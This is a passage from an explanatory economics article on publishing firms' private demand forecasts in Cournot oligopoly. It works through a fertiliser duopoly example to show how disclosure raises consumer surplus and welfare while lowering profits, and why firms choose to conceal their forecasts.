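# Public disclosure of private forecasts in oligopoly: when information sharing raises welfare but lowers firm profits

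## What is disclosed, by whom, and who gains or loses?

Public disclosure of private forecasts is the release to everyone, including competitors, of individual firms' advance information about demand, costs or their own ability to supply. Economists study it mainly in oligopolies, markets in which a few firms supply most of the output and each is large enough to move the price. This research, known as "information sharing in oligopoly", dates back to the late 1970s. Its best-known result is that disclosure can make the market as a whole better off while lowering the profits of the firms whose forecasts become public.

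Suppose two companies make fertiliser for the same region. Each must decide in winter how much to produce for spring, when the price will depend on their combined output. Each has paid for its own survey of farmers' planting plans, which is somewhat inaccurate and which its rival has not seen. The agriculture ministry now proposes to publish both surveys. In the standard models, both companies have good reason to object because of how they compete, even though each would get its rival's survey for free and the two surveys together describe demand better than either one alone.

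### Competition in quantities

The usual model of such a market is Cournot competition, named after the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 analysed two owners of mineral springs selling to the same public. Firms choose their quantities at the same time, and the price then settles at the level where buyers will take the total amount. The model suits goods that firms must commit to producing before they know the price. *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), an OECD background note for competition authorities, gives some commodity markets and electricity generation as examples.

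A small case without uncertainty, also used in Richter's *Incomplete Information in Cournot Oligopoly* (2013), shows the mechanism. Two companies produce at no cost, and the price equals 1 minus their total output. If one company expects the other to make a quantity r, its own output x will sell at 1 − r − x, and its profit, x(1 − r − x), is greatest when x is half of 1 − r. That quantity is its best reply. For example, the best reply is 1/4 if the rival makes 1/2 and 3/8 if the rival makes 1/4. The two outputs are best replies to each other only when each company makes 1/3, at which point neither gains by changing its output alone. Total output is then 2/3, the price is 1/3 and each company earns 1/9.

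A firm's best response here is to produce less as its rival produces more, and economists call quantities with this property strategic substitutes. The cut is only half the size of the rival's increase. If one firm expands by 0.1, the other cuts back by 0.05, so total output still rises. This matters for forecasts because a firm earns less whenever its rival produces more, and news of strong demand leads the rival to produce more.

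Real markets are more complicated than the Cournot model. Electricity producers, for instance, submit schedules of how much they would supply at each price. Kakhbod, Ozdaglar and Schneider (2018) acknowledge this in *Selling Wind*, a model of competing wind farms, but keep the Cournot assumption as a useful simplification, as does most of this literature.

### What a forecast tells a firm

The 1 in the price formula now stands for the strength of demand in a normal year. It might be 1.2 in a good spring and 0.8 in a poor one, and the companies must choose their output before they know which. Each company's survey is a private signal, an imperfect observation of demand that only that company has.

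A company should not take its survey at face value, because a high reading may mean that demand is strong or that the surveyors happened to talk to optimistic farmers. It should move its estimate from the usual value towards the reading by a fraction t = u/(u + τ), the signal's reliability, where u is the variance of demand (how widely it swings from year to year) and τ is the variance of the survey's error. If the two variances are equal, t is 1/2, so a reading of 1.2 when the usual value is 1 should lead the company to expect 1.1. This rule is exact when demand and errors are normally distributed. Li (1985), in *Cournot Oligopoly with Information Sharing*, pointed out that it also holds for several other distributions, some of which rule out negative demand.

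The company can also use its survey to predict what its rival will do. Having seen 1.2 and revised its estimate to 1.1, it expects the rival's survey to read about 1.1 too, and it expects the rival to discount that reading in turn and act on about 1.05. A company with good news therefore expects its rival to have picked up only part of it, and expands further than it would if the rival knew as much as it did. Firms in any market must estimate demand, but *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing* (Clarke, 1983) identified the need to estimate rivals' estimates as well as the feature peculiar to oligopoly.

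Each firm's best reply is now an output rule, which sets a quantity for every possible survey result, instead of a single quantity. The rules form a Bayesian Cournot equilibrium when no firm gains by departing from its own, given what it infers from its survey about the market and its rivals. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule for revising beliefs on new evidence. The economist John Harsanyi developed the general theory of such games in the late 1960s.

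When both surveys are published, the firms no longer have to guess about each other, because both act on the same forecast. Economists call this pooling. If the surveys' errors are independent, their average has a reliability of 2/3, so when both read 1.2, both firms expect demand of about 1.13. If one reads 1.2 and the other 0.8, both go back to expecting 1. *Supply Chain Information Sharing among Competitors* (2026) shows that two firms on a shared platform then play an ordinary Cournot game, with the common estimate in place of known demand.

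### Counting gains and losses

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay, added up over all units sold. In the example without uncertainty, the price is 1/3, so a farmer willing to pay 0.9 for a unit gains 0.9 − 1/3. Consumer surplus is 2/9 and each firm earns a profit of 1/9, so total welfare, the sum of surplus and profits, is 4/9. It would be 1/2 if the firms produced until the price fell to their cost of zero, but each firm holds back output to keep the price up.

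Total welfare counts a pound gained by a farmer the same as a pound gained by a shareholder. So if disclosure raises welfare and lowers profit, buyers gain more than the firms lose, though the firms are not necessarily compensated.

In any one year, publication can help buyers, hurt them, or leave the price unchanged. Suppose both surveys read 1.2. Each company, now surer that demand is strong, produces more than it would have on its own survey, and buyers gain. If both read 0.8, each company cuts output further than it would have, and buyers lose. If one reads 1.2 and the other 0.8, the first company drops its planned expansion and the second drops its planned cut, so total output and the price stay where they would have been, and sales move from one company to the other. A ministry that publishes surveys every winter commits to publishing in all these cases. Economists therefore compare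 expected values, which are averages over every possible year, weighted by probability and calculated before anyone has seen a signal. The firms in the models also care only about expected profit. Firms that dislike risk might rank the outcomes differently, because each firm's output varies by different amounts under concealment and disclosure. *Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough 1993) attaches this qualification to the standard result.

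### Four arrangements that look alike

The ministry's plan publishes information that two producers already hold separately, without commissioning a new survey. Everyone sees it, including a third producer that has never surveyed anyone and discloses nothing.

A trade association can collect its members' surveys and circulate them only to members. Darrough contrasts this with a securities regulator, whose disclosure requirements are compulsory and mostly public. An association can also insist on reciprocal access, so that only firms that contribute a forecast receive the pooled one. In their survey *Information sharing in oligopoly*, Currarini and Feri describe information shared on these terms as a club good, whereas under public disclosure a firm that discloses nothing can still read what the others release. The terms affect which firms take part, but matter much less for the market once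 every firm does. Kirby (1988) observed that when the only options are no sharing and full sharing, the early papers' results are the same under either arrangement. Buyers in these models respond only to the price, so letting them read the forecasts too doesn't change output.

Digital platforms can share firms' forecasts in place of the association, and may add noise to them first. In *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (2026), when firms share through a platform, a noisier signal lowers the expected surplus of both buyers and firms.

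New forecasts can also come from outside the industry, for example from a weather service or a statistical office. These add to what everyone knows and leave each firm's own signal private. According to *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022), more public information of this sort can still reduce the firms' total profit in a Cournot market, at least when the quality of their private information stays fixed. An outside forecast is easily confused with a forced release of the firms' own information. Kakhbod and colleagues discuss better public weather forecasting, but they model the limiting case in which someone monitors each wind farm's actual availability and shares it, which amounts to full disclosure of the firms' private information. They find that this always raises welfare but does not always raise profits.

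Firms that have read the same forecasts still compete and choose their outputs separately, unlike firms that agree on output or price. If the two companies in the small example agreed to make 1/4 each, the price would rise to 1/2, each would earn 1/8 instead of 1/9, consumer surplus would fall from 2/9 to 1/8, and total welfare would drop to 3/8. Clarke treats collusion under uncertainty as two steps, in which firms first settle on a common estimate of the market and then restrict output. Publishing forecasts completes only the first step, but it may make the second easier, which is why competition authorities watch it.

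### Deciding before the forecast arrives

Nearly all the results assume ex ante commitment, meaning that a firm, or a regulator on its behalf, decides whether to disclose before the signal arrives and is bound by that decision whatever the signal is. In Li's model, each firm first chooses how much of its information to release, then the signals arrive and an "outside agency" passes them on as promised.

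If a firm does not commit to a disclosure policy in advance, its choice to disclose or stay silent is itself informative. A fertiliser company whose survey reads 0.8 would want its rival to see it, since the rival would cut production. One whose survey reads 1.2 would rather keep quiet, but the rival can work this out and will take silence as a hint of high demand. Darrough found that firms that would commit in advance to concealing their demand forecasts disclose virtually all of them if they decide only after seeing the forecast. A voluntary release at that stage is therefore poor evidence that the firm favours disclosure as a policy. Darrough also assumes that auditors have checked whatever a firm releases, or could do so cheaply. Disclosures in these models may be imprecise but are not deliberately false.

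### How the question arose

The fertiliser case resembles the one that started the literature. Ponssard (1979), in *The Strategic Role of Information on the Demand Function in an Oligopolistic Market*, asked whether competing firms should share a market survey. He found that consumers benefit from the survey, but its value to the firms drops sharply as more of them share it, perhaps enough to cancel the saving from splitting its cost. Novshek and Sonnenschein (1982), in *Fulfilled Expectations Cournot Duopoly with Information Acquisition and Release*, studied two firms' incentives to acquire and release such information and concluded that firms are indifferent to complete pooling.

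Clarke traced that indifference to Novshek and Sonnenschein's assumption that each firm expects its rival's signal to match its own, which is consistent only if the signals contain no error. With the expectations worked out properly, Clarke showed, the firms in an industry never all gain by pooling their information unless they can also cooperate on output. The indifference holds only when signals are perfect or worthless. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, showed that with substitute goods, whatever its rival does, a firm does best to conceal its demand forecast if it sets quantities and to share it if it sets prices. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that concealment remains the only equilibrium among quantity-setters however strongly their signals are correlated. Li obtained the same result for any number of firms when the uncertainty is common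 to all of them, but found full revelation when it concerns each firm separately. Raith (1993), in *A general model of information sharing in oligopoly*, brought virtually all of these models together as special cases of one.

When firms with equally good forecasts of a common demand choose quantities of the same product, making those forecasts public raises expected consumer surplus and total welfare but lowers the firms' expected profits. Disclosure can instead raise profits when the forecasts concern each firm's own costs or capacity, when the products differ enough, or when the firms compete on price, and in some of these cases buyers lose.

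## What happens to output, prices, consumers and profits when demand forecasts are made public?

The model has n firms (n ≥ 2) making the same product. The price is a + θ − Q, where Q is the firms' total output, a is the normal strength of demand and θ (theta) is this year's departure from normal. θ has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance u. Each firm sees a signal s, which is θ plus an error of variance τ, and the errors are independent across firms. In the fertiliser example a is 1, so a survey reading of 1.2 is a signal of 0.2. Production costs nothing, but the model also covers a constant cost per unit if a is read as demand minus that cost, as Clarke does. Clarke and Li both solved this model, and *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* uses it in the same notation.

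### Output when forecasts stay private

A firm's best reply is still to produce half the demand it expects its rivals to leave. After seeing its signal s, the firm expects both θ and each rival's signal to be ts, where t is the signal's reliability.

Suppose every firm follows a rule of the form A + Bs, with A and B still to find. A firm that has seen s then expects each of its n − 1 rivals to make A + Bts, and its best reply is

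½[a + ts − (n − 1)(A + Bts)].

In equilibrium this must equal A + Bs whatever the value of s. The terms without s must therefore match, which gives 2A = a − (n − 1)A, and the terms in s must match, which gives 2B = t − (n − 1)tB. Solving these two equations gives each firm's output:

q = a/(n + 1) + ts/(2 + (n − 1)t).

A firm produces a/(n + 1) in a normal year and adjusts its output up or down in response to its signal. Li proved that this is the model's only equilibrium, linear or nonlinear.

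Two fertiliser companies expect demand to be 1 before they see their surveys, each of which has a reliability of ½. Each company produces one third plus a fifth of the difference between its survey reading and 1, so a company with a reading of 1.2 produces 0.373. If it assumed its rival had the same estimate, as firms do in Novshek and Sonnenschein's model, it would produce only 0.367, a third of its revised estimate of 1.1.

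### Output when forecasts are public

The average of all n signals has a reliability of nt/(1 + (n − 1)t), which is 2/3 for two surveys with t = ½. The best forecast of θ from all the signals, μ, is the average signal times this reliability, and its variance, V, is u times the same reliability.

Every firm then produces the ordinary Cournot quantity for demand of a + μ, which is (a + μ)/(n + 1). A firm's own signal adds no information, because μ already includes it.

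Because s and μ both average zero over the years, each firm's average output and the average price are both a/(n + 1), whether or not the forecasts are published. This holds as long as the price can fall as far as the formula implies. Disclosure therefore creates gains and losses only by changing how output varies from year to year.

The table gives figures for the fertiliser example. In each cell, the figure before the arrow applies when the surveys stay private, and the figure after it applies when the ministry publishes them. Prices and profits are expected values given both surveys.

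| Survey readings | Total output | Price | Consumer surplus | Profit of both firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 0.747 → 0.756 | 0.387 → 0.378 | 0.2788 → 0.2854 | 0.2887 → 0.2854 |
| 1.2 and 0.8 | 0.667 → 0.667 | 0.333 → 0.333 | 0.2222 → 0.2222 | 0.2222 → 0.2222 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.587 → 0.578 | 0.280 → 0.289 | 0.1721 → 0.1669 | 0.1643 → 0.1669 |

Publishing the surveys raises output by 0.009 when both are good and lowers it by 0.009 when both are bad. Buyers gain 0.0067 in the good case and lose 0.0052 in the bad one, while the firms lose 0.0033 and gain 0.0026, respectively. Good and bad surveys are equally likely, so on average buyers gain and the firms lose.

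### How far total output moves

The general proof is short if one looks at total output instead of each firm's share. Write k for 1 + (n − 1)t, which lies between 1 (worthless signals) and n (perfect ones). When forecasts stay private, adding up the n output rules gives

Q = na/(n + 1) + [k/(k + 1)]μ,

and when they are public,

Q = na/(n + 1) + [n/(n + 1)]μ.

The first formula contains μ even though no firm knows μ. Each firm responds to its own signal, and because the signals are equally accurate, total output depends only on their sum, from which μ can be calculated. Total output therefore already reflects all the information the firms hold, but it responds too weakly. With two firms and t = ½, k is 1.5, and total output moves by 0.6 for each unit of μ when the surveys are private and by 0.667 when they are public. Publication makes total output move more with demand but leaves its correlation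 with demand unchanged.

Neither Clarke nor Li writes total output this way, but the formulas above follow from adding up the firms' outputs under the output rules in both papers. Li derives an expression for the gap between the two totals while proving the limit results discussed below, and it reduces to the difference between these formulas.

Let c be the response of total output to μ, so c is k/(k + 1) with private forecasts and n/(n + 1) with public ones. The gains to buyers and firms from the forecasts depend on c and V.

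The buyer who values the good most would pay a + θ, each further unit is worth slightly less, and the price is a + θ − Q. Consumer surplus is therefore a triangle with base Q and height Q, so it equals ½Q². On average, this is ½c²V plus a fixed amount that depends on a and n.

Given all the signals, the expected price is a + μ − Q. Multiplying this by Q and averaging gives the firms' expected total profit, which is a fixed amount plus c(1 − c)V. Adding expected consumer surplus gives total welfare, and the part of it that depends on information is ½[1 − (1 − c)²]V.

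Whenever signals are informative but imperfect (0 < t < 1), k is between 1 and n. Publication therefore raises c, which starts above ½ and stays below 1. Consumer surplus rises because c² rises, and welfare rises because (1 − c)² falls. Profit falls because c(1 − c) is greatest at c = ½ and falls as c rises further. These results hold for any number of firms above one.

A cartel that shared its members' forecasts and maximised joint profit would set c at ½. Given the firms' information, total welfare is highest when c is 1, so that output rises one for one with expected demand and the forecasts never move the expected price. Competing firms already have a c between ½ and 1, and pooling their forecasts moves it away from the joint-profit maximum and towards the welfare maximum.

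### The formulas and an example

Writing k, n and V in the original notation gives these expressions for the part of each surplus that depends on information. The numbers are for n = 2, u = 1 and t = ½.

| | Private forecasts | Public forecasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per firm | ut / (2 + (n − 1)t)² | nut / [(n + 1)²(1 + (n − 1)t)] | 0.0800 → 0.0741 |
| Consumer surplus | ½nut(1 + (n − 1)t) / (2 + (n − 1)t)² | ½n³ut / [(n + 1)²(1 + (n − 1)t)] | 0.1200 → 0.1481 |
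| Total welfare | ½nut(3 + (n − 1)t) / (2 + (n − 1)t)² | ½n²(n + 2)ut / [(n + 1)²(1 + (n − 1)t)] | 0.2800 → 0.2963 |

The gain in welfare from publication is

nut[(n + 1)² − (2 + (n − 1)t)²] / [2(1 + (n − 1)t)(n + 1)²(2 + (n − 1)t)²],

which is positive because 2 + (n − 1)t is less than n + 1 whenever t is less than 1. In the example the two firms lose 0.0119 between them, buyers gain 0.0281 and welfare rises by 0.0163.

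All six expressions match the surpluses derived in *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* once the platform's own signal and added noise are removed. They also match Clarke's formulas when the firms' signals are equally accurate, and Li's expression for a firm's lost profit reduces to the difference between the two profit entries. Li proved that profit falls. Clarke gives the ranking of all three surpluses but prints no proof for buyers and welfare, so the argument from c above and the single fraction for the welfare gain are derived here from the published formulas. The fall in profit is also consistent with Raith's general condition, reported by Currarini and Feri, under which pooling forecasts of a common demand raises profits. For firms selling identical goods, that condition would require fewer than one firm.

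These amounts are usually small next to the fixed part of profit and surplus. In the fertiliser market, if demand typically differs from its normal level by 0.2, u is 0.04. Each company's expected profit then falls from 0.1143 to 0.1141, or 0.2 per cent, while consumer surplus rises by 0.5 per cent and welfare by 0.14 per cent. The model is more reliable on the direction of these changes than on their size. The changes grow with u, so they matter most in markets where demand swings widely.

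The normal distribution is assumed for convenience, but it allows negative prices and outputs. Vives (2007), in *Aggregation of information in simple market mechanisms*, points out that choosing suitable variances keeps the probability of this small. With the fertiliser numbers, the price would fall below zero in about six years out of a thousand if the surveys stayed private, and in between four and five if the ministry published them.

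### Why the firms lose

A firm earns more from its forecast if its own output is high when demand is high. It earns less if its output swings about for other reasons, and less again if rivals expand at the same time as it does. With two firms, the part of a firm's expected profit that depends on information is

(covariance of its output with demand) − (variance of its output) − (covariance of its output with its rival's).

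In the example with u = 1 and t = ½, this is 0.2000 − 0.0800 − 0.0400 = 0.0800 when forecasts are private and 0.2222 − 0.0741 − 0.0741 = 0.0741 when they are public.

Publication raises each firm's profit by 0.0222 because its output fits demand better, and by another 0.0059 because its output is steadier when it no longer reacts to the errors in its own survey alone. But both firms now act on the same number, so the correlation between their outputs rises from ½ to 1. This lowers each firm's profit by 0.0341, more than the two gains combined. Currarini and Feri describe the same trade-off between finer information and more closely correlated strategies, and Clarke had earlier noted that pooling might cut profits by making the firms' decisions more alike.

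Private forecasts also protect the firms from each other. If a firm's survey is imperfect, its rivals can't rely on it to expand in every good year, and a rival that spots high demand can serve some of what the firm has missed. Publishing the forecasts removes that opportunity. In the table of survey results, the firms lose when both surveys are good. Each had allowed for a less optimistic rival, and now both expand further, although joint profit would be higher if both produced less.

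The same force can make firms worse off even without disclosure. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* shows that, with n > 3 firms, slightly more noise in everyone's private signals would raise profits if the signals' reliability t is above 2/(n − 1). For example, five firms whose surveys had a reliability above ½ would all earn more if all their surveys were slightly less accurate, because their outputs would move together less. Once the forecasts are public, the firms' outputs are already perfectly correlated, so more accurate surveys always raise profits, even though the move from private to shared forecasts lowers them.

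### Why buyers gain

Publication changes neither average output nor the average price, so buyers gain only because it lowers the price in years when they buy more and raises it in years when they buy less. After two good surveys, publication lowers the price by about 0.009, and buyers purchase about 0.75 units. After two bad surveys, it raises the price by about 0.009, and they purchase only about 0.58 units.

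Publication makes each company's output vary less, as shown above, but makes the industry's total output vary more. When the surveys are private, the companies' responses to their separate survey errors partly cancel out. When the surveys are public, the companies change their output together, and the variance of total output rises from 0.24 to 0.296 in the example. The part of consumer surplus that depends on information equals half of this variance.

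Prices, by contrast, become steadier. A surge in demand pushes the price up, but output now rises more in response, which pushes it back down. In the example, the variance of the price falls from 0.44 to 0.407. It follows from the formula for Q that this fall is always exactly twice the gain in welfare. Society gains because more responsive output moves production from weak years to strong ones. When the price stays high in a strong year, firms are turning away buyers who would pay more than the zero cost of serving them. When it drops far in a weak year, firms have made units of little value to anyone.

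### Markets with many firms

Competition among many firms drives the price towards cost whether or not their forecasts are public. Li showed that total output with private forecasts also converges to what it would be if the firms pooled them, so that profits and welfare in the two cases converge as well. In the notation above, k grows along with n, so k/(k + 1) and n/(n + 1) both approach 1. These are the figures for u = 1 and t = ½:

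| Number of firms | Industry profit | Consumer surplus | Gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.160 → 0.148 | 0.120 → 0.148 | 0.0163 |
| 3 | 0.167 → 0.141 | 0.167 → 0.211 | 0.0182 |
| 5 | 0.156 → 0.116 | 0.234 → 0.289 | 0.0145 |
| 10 | 0.118 → 0.075 | 0.325 → 0.376 | 0.0070 |
| 20 | 0.076 → 0.043 | 0.397 → 0.432 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.019 → 0.010 | 0.476 → 0.485 | 0.0001 |

The welfare gain from publishing forecasts is largest with three firms, and the industry's loss is largest with eight. Beyond eight firms both shrink. The welfare gain falls roughly with the inverse square of the number of firms, and the industry's loss falls more slowly, roughly with the inverse of the number. In a market of twenty firms, buyers gain 0.035 from publication, and almost all of it comes out of profits. A ministry that cared only about total welfare would have little reason to publish forecasts in such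 a market, though publication would still matter to buyers and firms.

The loss also stays large relative to the profit firms earn from their information. As n grows, the share of that profit they keep after publication approaches t. With one hundred firms and t = ½, publication removes nearly half of it, though the profit is very small to begin with.

Li's result depends on "the total amount of information" in the industry growing without limit, as it does if each new firm brings a survey as good as the others'. If a fixed amount of information is instead spread over more and more firms, the effect of disclosure persists. Suppose that thousands of small producers each have only a faint idea of demand, but that all their signals together would give a forecast with a reliability of 2/3. Then nt is 2, k is 3, and total output moves by only ¾ of μ when the forecasts are private, but would move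 by almost the whole of μ if they were published. With u = 1, publication would raise welfare from 0.3125 to 0.3333 and reduce the industry's profit from information from 0.125 to nothing. Disclosure would matter more for welfare in that market than in the duopoly, so Li's result does not mean that disclosure stops mattering whenever there are many firms.

Many firms can together produce the efficient amount even though none of them knows the state of demand. Vives explains this with a two-state example based on work by the economist Thomas Palfrey. Demand is either high or low, and each of very many firms gets a signal that is right with a probability above one half. Firms expand as long as they expect the price to exceed their cost, so in equilibrium the expected price equals cost whichever signal a firm gets. Because firms with a high signal and firms with a low one put different weights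 on the two states, both groups can expect a price equal to cost only if the price equals cost in each state, which is the efficient outcome.

The argument fails if some firms would choose negative output were it possible. In an example from Vives, demand is 0 in the low state and 1 in the high state, costs are zero, and firms with a low signal produce nothing. If signals are right three times out of four, total output is 0.9 in the high state, where 1 is efficient, and 0.3 in the low state, where zero is efficient. The argument also depends on a constant cost per unit. With rising costs, firms with different signals produce at different marginal costs, and some waste remains however many firms there are.

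### Accurate, poor and unequal forecasts

Publication also has little effect when the forecasts are very good, because each firm already knows demand almost exactly. It learns little from its rivals' surveys and already knows what they will do. For two firms and u = 1, publication lowers profit per firm by 0.0059 at t = ½, 0.0039 at t = ¾ and 0.0018 at t = 0.9. The loss is also small when the forecasts are very poor, at 0.0025 for t = 0.1, because there is little information to publish. The loss is largest when reliability is a little under one half, while the welfare gain is largest at a reliability of about 0.35.

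The results so far assume that all firms have equally good forecasts. Clarke also solved the two-firm case with unequal forecasts, where disclosure need not lower both firms' profits. If the forecasts' reliabilities are t₁ and t₂, the first firm's profit from its information is ut₁(2 − t₂)²/(4 − t₁t₂)² when both keep their forecasts private, and swapping t₁ and t₂ gives the second firm's. When the forecasts are public, each firm earns one ninth of the variance of the pooled forecast from this information.

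Suppose one fertiliser company runs a careful survey with a reliability of 0.8 and the other a cheap one with a reliability of 0.2, and again let u be 1. When the forecasts are published, the careful company's profit from information falls from 0.176 to 0.090, and the other's rises from 0.020 to 0.090. Together they lose 0.015, while buyers gain 0.059 and welfare rises by 0.043. More generally, as long as forecasts are private, a firm that improves its survey raises its own profit and lowers its rival's. A good survey therefore gives a firm an advantage over its competitors as well as information about the market, and publication removes that advantage.

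Clarke found that two firms can gain jointly from publication, but only if one has a reliability above 0.96 and the other above 0.57. With reliabilities of 0.98 and 0.7, joint profit from information rises from 0.2171 to 0.2180. The better-informed firm loses 0.042 and the other gains 0.043, barely enough to compensate it. With three or more firms, joint profit never rises, whatever the quality of their forecasts. Clarke's ranking for buyers and for welfare holds in all these cases, so publication never harms buyers or lowers welfare in this model. The fertiliser companies may disagree about the ministry's plan, because the one with the poor survey has good reason to support it.

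## Would a firm disclose its forecast of its own accord?

If the ministry drops its plan, each of the two fertiliser companies can decide whether to publish its own survey, and each can read whatever the other publishes. In the standard model, neither publishes, and both earn more than they would if both published.

### The disclosure game

The companies play the two-stage game described earlier. Each commits to publishing or concealing its forecast before the surveys come in, then chooses its output knowing what the other has committed to.

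Economists solve such a game backwards. They work out the equilibrium outputs and expected profits for every combination of first-stage choices, then treat those profits as the first-stage payoffs. The resulting equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means it doesn't rest on any threat or promise about output that a company would not carry out.

The profits are already known when neither company publishes its survey and when both do, so the remaining case is the one in which only company A publishes. Its rival B then knows everything A knows and can predict A's output exactly. A allows for this and produces one third of the demand it expects, as it would if its survey were the only one and both companies could see it. B produces the same quantity plus half of the amount by which its own survey changes the demand forecast. B adjusts by half, as a monopolist would, because A cannot see B's survey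 and so will not react to it.

With u = 1 and t = ½, A's forecast has a variance of ½, and A earns one ninth of that, or 0.0556, from its information. The second survey adds 1/6 to the variance, and B earns a quarter of that addition plus the same 0.0556, for a total of 0.0972. The table gives each company's profit from information, with A's figure first.

| | B conceals | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
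| A conceals | 0.0800, 0.0800 | 0.0972, 0.0556 |
| A publishes | 0.0556, 0.0972 | 0.0741, 0.0741 |

If B conceals its forecast, A earns 0.0800 by concealing and 0.0556 by publishing. If B publishes, A earns 0.0972 by concealing and 0.0741 by publishing. Concealing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both firms conceal.

This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Publishing lowers A's profit by about 0.024 and raises B's by less than 0.019, so joint profit falls with each survey released, from 0.1600 to 0.1528 to 0.1481. The companies would therefore not want a binding agreement to share. They would not share under reciprocal access either, because each earns 0.0800 if neither shares and 0.0741 if both do.

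The dilemma does appear when the products are different enough. Suppose an extra tonne from B lowers the price of A's product by only half as much as an extra tonne from A does. Concealing is still dominant, but each company earns 0.0988 if both conceal and 0.1067 if both publish. Darrough found that this happens whenever the fraction, one half in this example, is below about 0.83, in a model where each firm observes a separate part of demand. With the overlapping surveys of the fertiliser example, the limit is about 0.73. Darrough pointed out that firms in that position have a reason to lobby for compulsory disclosure, even though none of them would disclose voluntarily.

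### Why silence pays on average

A single survey result shows where the loss comes from. In the earlier market, where normal demand is 1, suppose that A's survey reads 1.2 and B keeps its own survey private. If A also keeps its survey private, it produces 0.373 and expects B to produce 0.353. If A publishes, B raises its estimate of demand, which gives it a reason to produce more, but it also expects A to expand, which gives it a reason to produce less. The first effect is larger, so A expects B to produce 0.367 and cuts its own output to the same amount. A's expected profit falls from 0.139 to 0.134.

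If A publishes a survey reading of 0.8, B cuts its output, A produces 0.300 instead of 0.293, and A's expected profit rises from 0.086 to 0.090. But A gains less from publishing a bad survey than it loses from publishing an equally good one, because it sells more in good years, so a lower price reduces its profit more.

Darrough explains this by the variability of output. A firm that produces its best reply expects a profit equal to the square of its output. Squares grow faster than the numbers themselves, so a firm gains on average from anything that makes its output vary more. A private survey moves A's output by a fifth of the difference between the reading and 1. A published one moves it by only a sixth, because B adjusts its output in response.

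Currarini and Feri trace the result to two effects that Raith identified. The disclosing firm loses when a rival learns more about the rival's own market, if outputs are strategic substitutes, but always gains when a rival learns more about the disclosing firm's situation. A forecast of common demand has both effects, and the harmful one is stronger. A forecast about the disclosing firm alone, such as one of its own capacity, has only the helpful effect.

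### Disclosing part of a forecast

A firm in this market does best by disclosing nothing, even when it can publish a less precise version of its survey. Gal-Or allowed for this option by letting each firm choose how complete its disclosure would be. Darrough, who builds on Gal-Or's method, has each firm choose how much random error to add to its signal before releasing it, from none (full disclosure) to infinite (no disclosure). Intermediate amounts of error give intermediate profits. If B conceals and A adds an error as large as the one its survey already contains, A earns 0.0651, compared with 0.0556 from full disclosure and 0.0800 from silence.

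Li models partial disclosure differently, as the release of part of the data. A company that has interviewed a hundred farmers could, for instance, publish forty of the interviews. Li proved that if firms must publish everything or nothing, the only equilibrium is for none to disclose, because a firm loses by disclosing no matter how many others do. If firms can publish any fraction, Li proved that disclosing nothing is the only equilibrium in which they all make the same choice, and conjectured that there are no other equilibria.

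The incentive to conceal can be small even though concealment is a dominant strategy. Li showed that it approaches zero as the number of firms or the accuracy of their signals grows, and concluded that any amount of disclosure is consistent with equilibrium in a large enough market. In the fertiliser duopoly, a company that publishes its survey loses about 0.9 per cent of its profit if demand typically differs from its normal level by 0.2. A modest benefit from another source could outweigh that loss.

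### Reports that nobody can check

The game so far assumes that an outside body releases each survey accurately. If the companies report their own surveys and nobody can check them, A could understate demand. Suppose its survey result is 1.2 and it announces 0.8. If B believed the announcement, A would expect a profit of 0.147, compared with 0.134 from telling the truth and 0.139 from staying silent, because B's own survey would only partly correct the lie. But A would want to announce weak demand whatever its survey result, and B knows this, so B ignores the announcement.

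Ziv (1993), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly: The Truth-Telling Problem*, proved that firms able to send misleading information always will. In Ziv's model, firms have private information about their own costs, and each gains by claiming the lowest possible cost because a rival that expects it to produce a lot will produce less. Stadler (2012), in *Simultaneous Signaling in Markets with Private Demand Information*, found that firms with private information about demand for their own product will claim the highest possible demand. The direction of the lie therefore depends on the kind of information, since a quantity-setting firm understates demand that is common to all firms but overstates demand for its own product.

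One remedy is to make certain announcements expensive. In Ziv's scheme, a firm must spend money to send its message, and the cost is set to make exaggeration unprofitable. Rivals must be able to see the spending, and Stadler suggests advertising that has no other purpose. The cost may exceed what the firms gain from sharing. With Stadler's demand distribution, signalling is worthwhile only if very high demand is rare but possible, and in the middle of the range the products must also be different enough.

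Goltsman and Pavlov (2014), in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, found a cheaper remedy for the problem that each firm knows only its own cost. In their example, the price is 3 minus total output, and each of two firms has a unit cost of either 0 or 2. Suppose that a firm has low costs with probability 0.7 and can produce at most 0.9. A low-cost firm always produces 0.9. A high-cost firm produces a third if it knows its rival also has high costs, but only 0.05 if it thinks its rival has low costs. If the firms announce their costs and believe each other, a high-cost firm expects a profit of 0.035 from honesty and 0.069 from claiming to have low costs, so honest announcements are not an equilibrium.

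Suppose instead that both firms report privately to a trusted mediator, who announces that both have high costs if both say so, and otherwise announces nothing. A high-cost firm that lies can still lead its rival to produce less, but it no longer learns its rival's cost before choosing its own output. Lying now yields only 0.032, which is less than honesty yields. With this capacity limit, the scheme works as long as the probability of low cost is at least 0.63.

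Both remedies exist because firms gain from an honest exchange of information about their own costs. The fertiliser companies would not use either, since they prefer keeping their surveys private even to an honest exchange. A ministry that required them to report would still face the truth-telling problem, because each company would want its published survey to show weak demand. The ministry would have to check the surveys or collect the data itself.

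### When reports can be checked

Suppose instead that a company can prove what its survey found, for example by handing over the interview records, and decides whether to do so after seeing the results. It will then publish the results if they show low demand, and its rival will take silence as a hint that demand is high.

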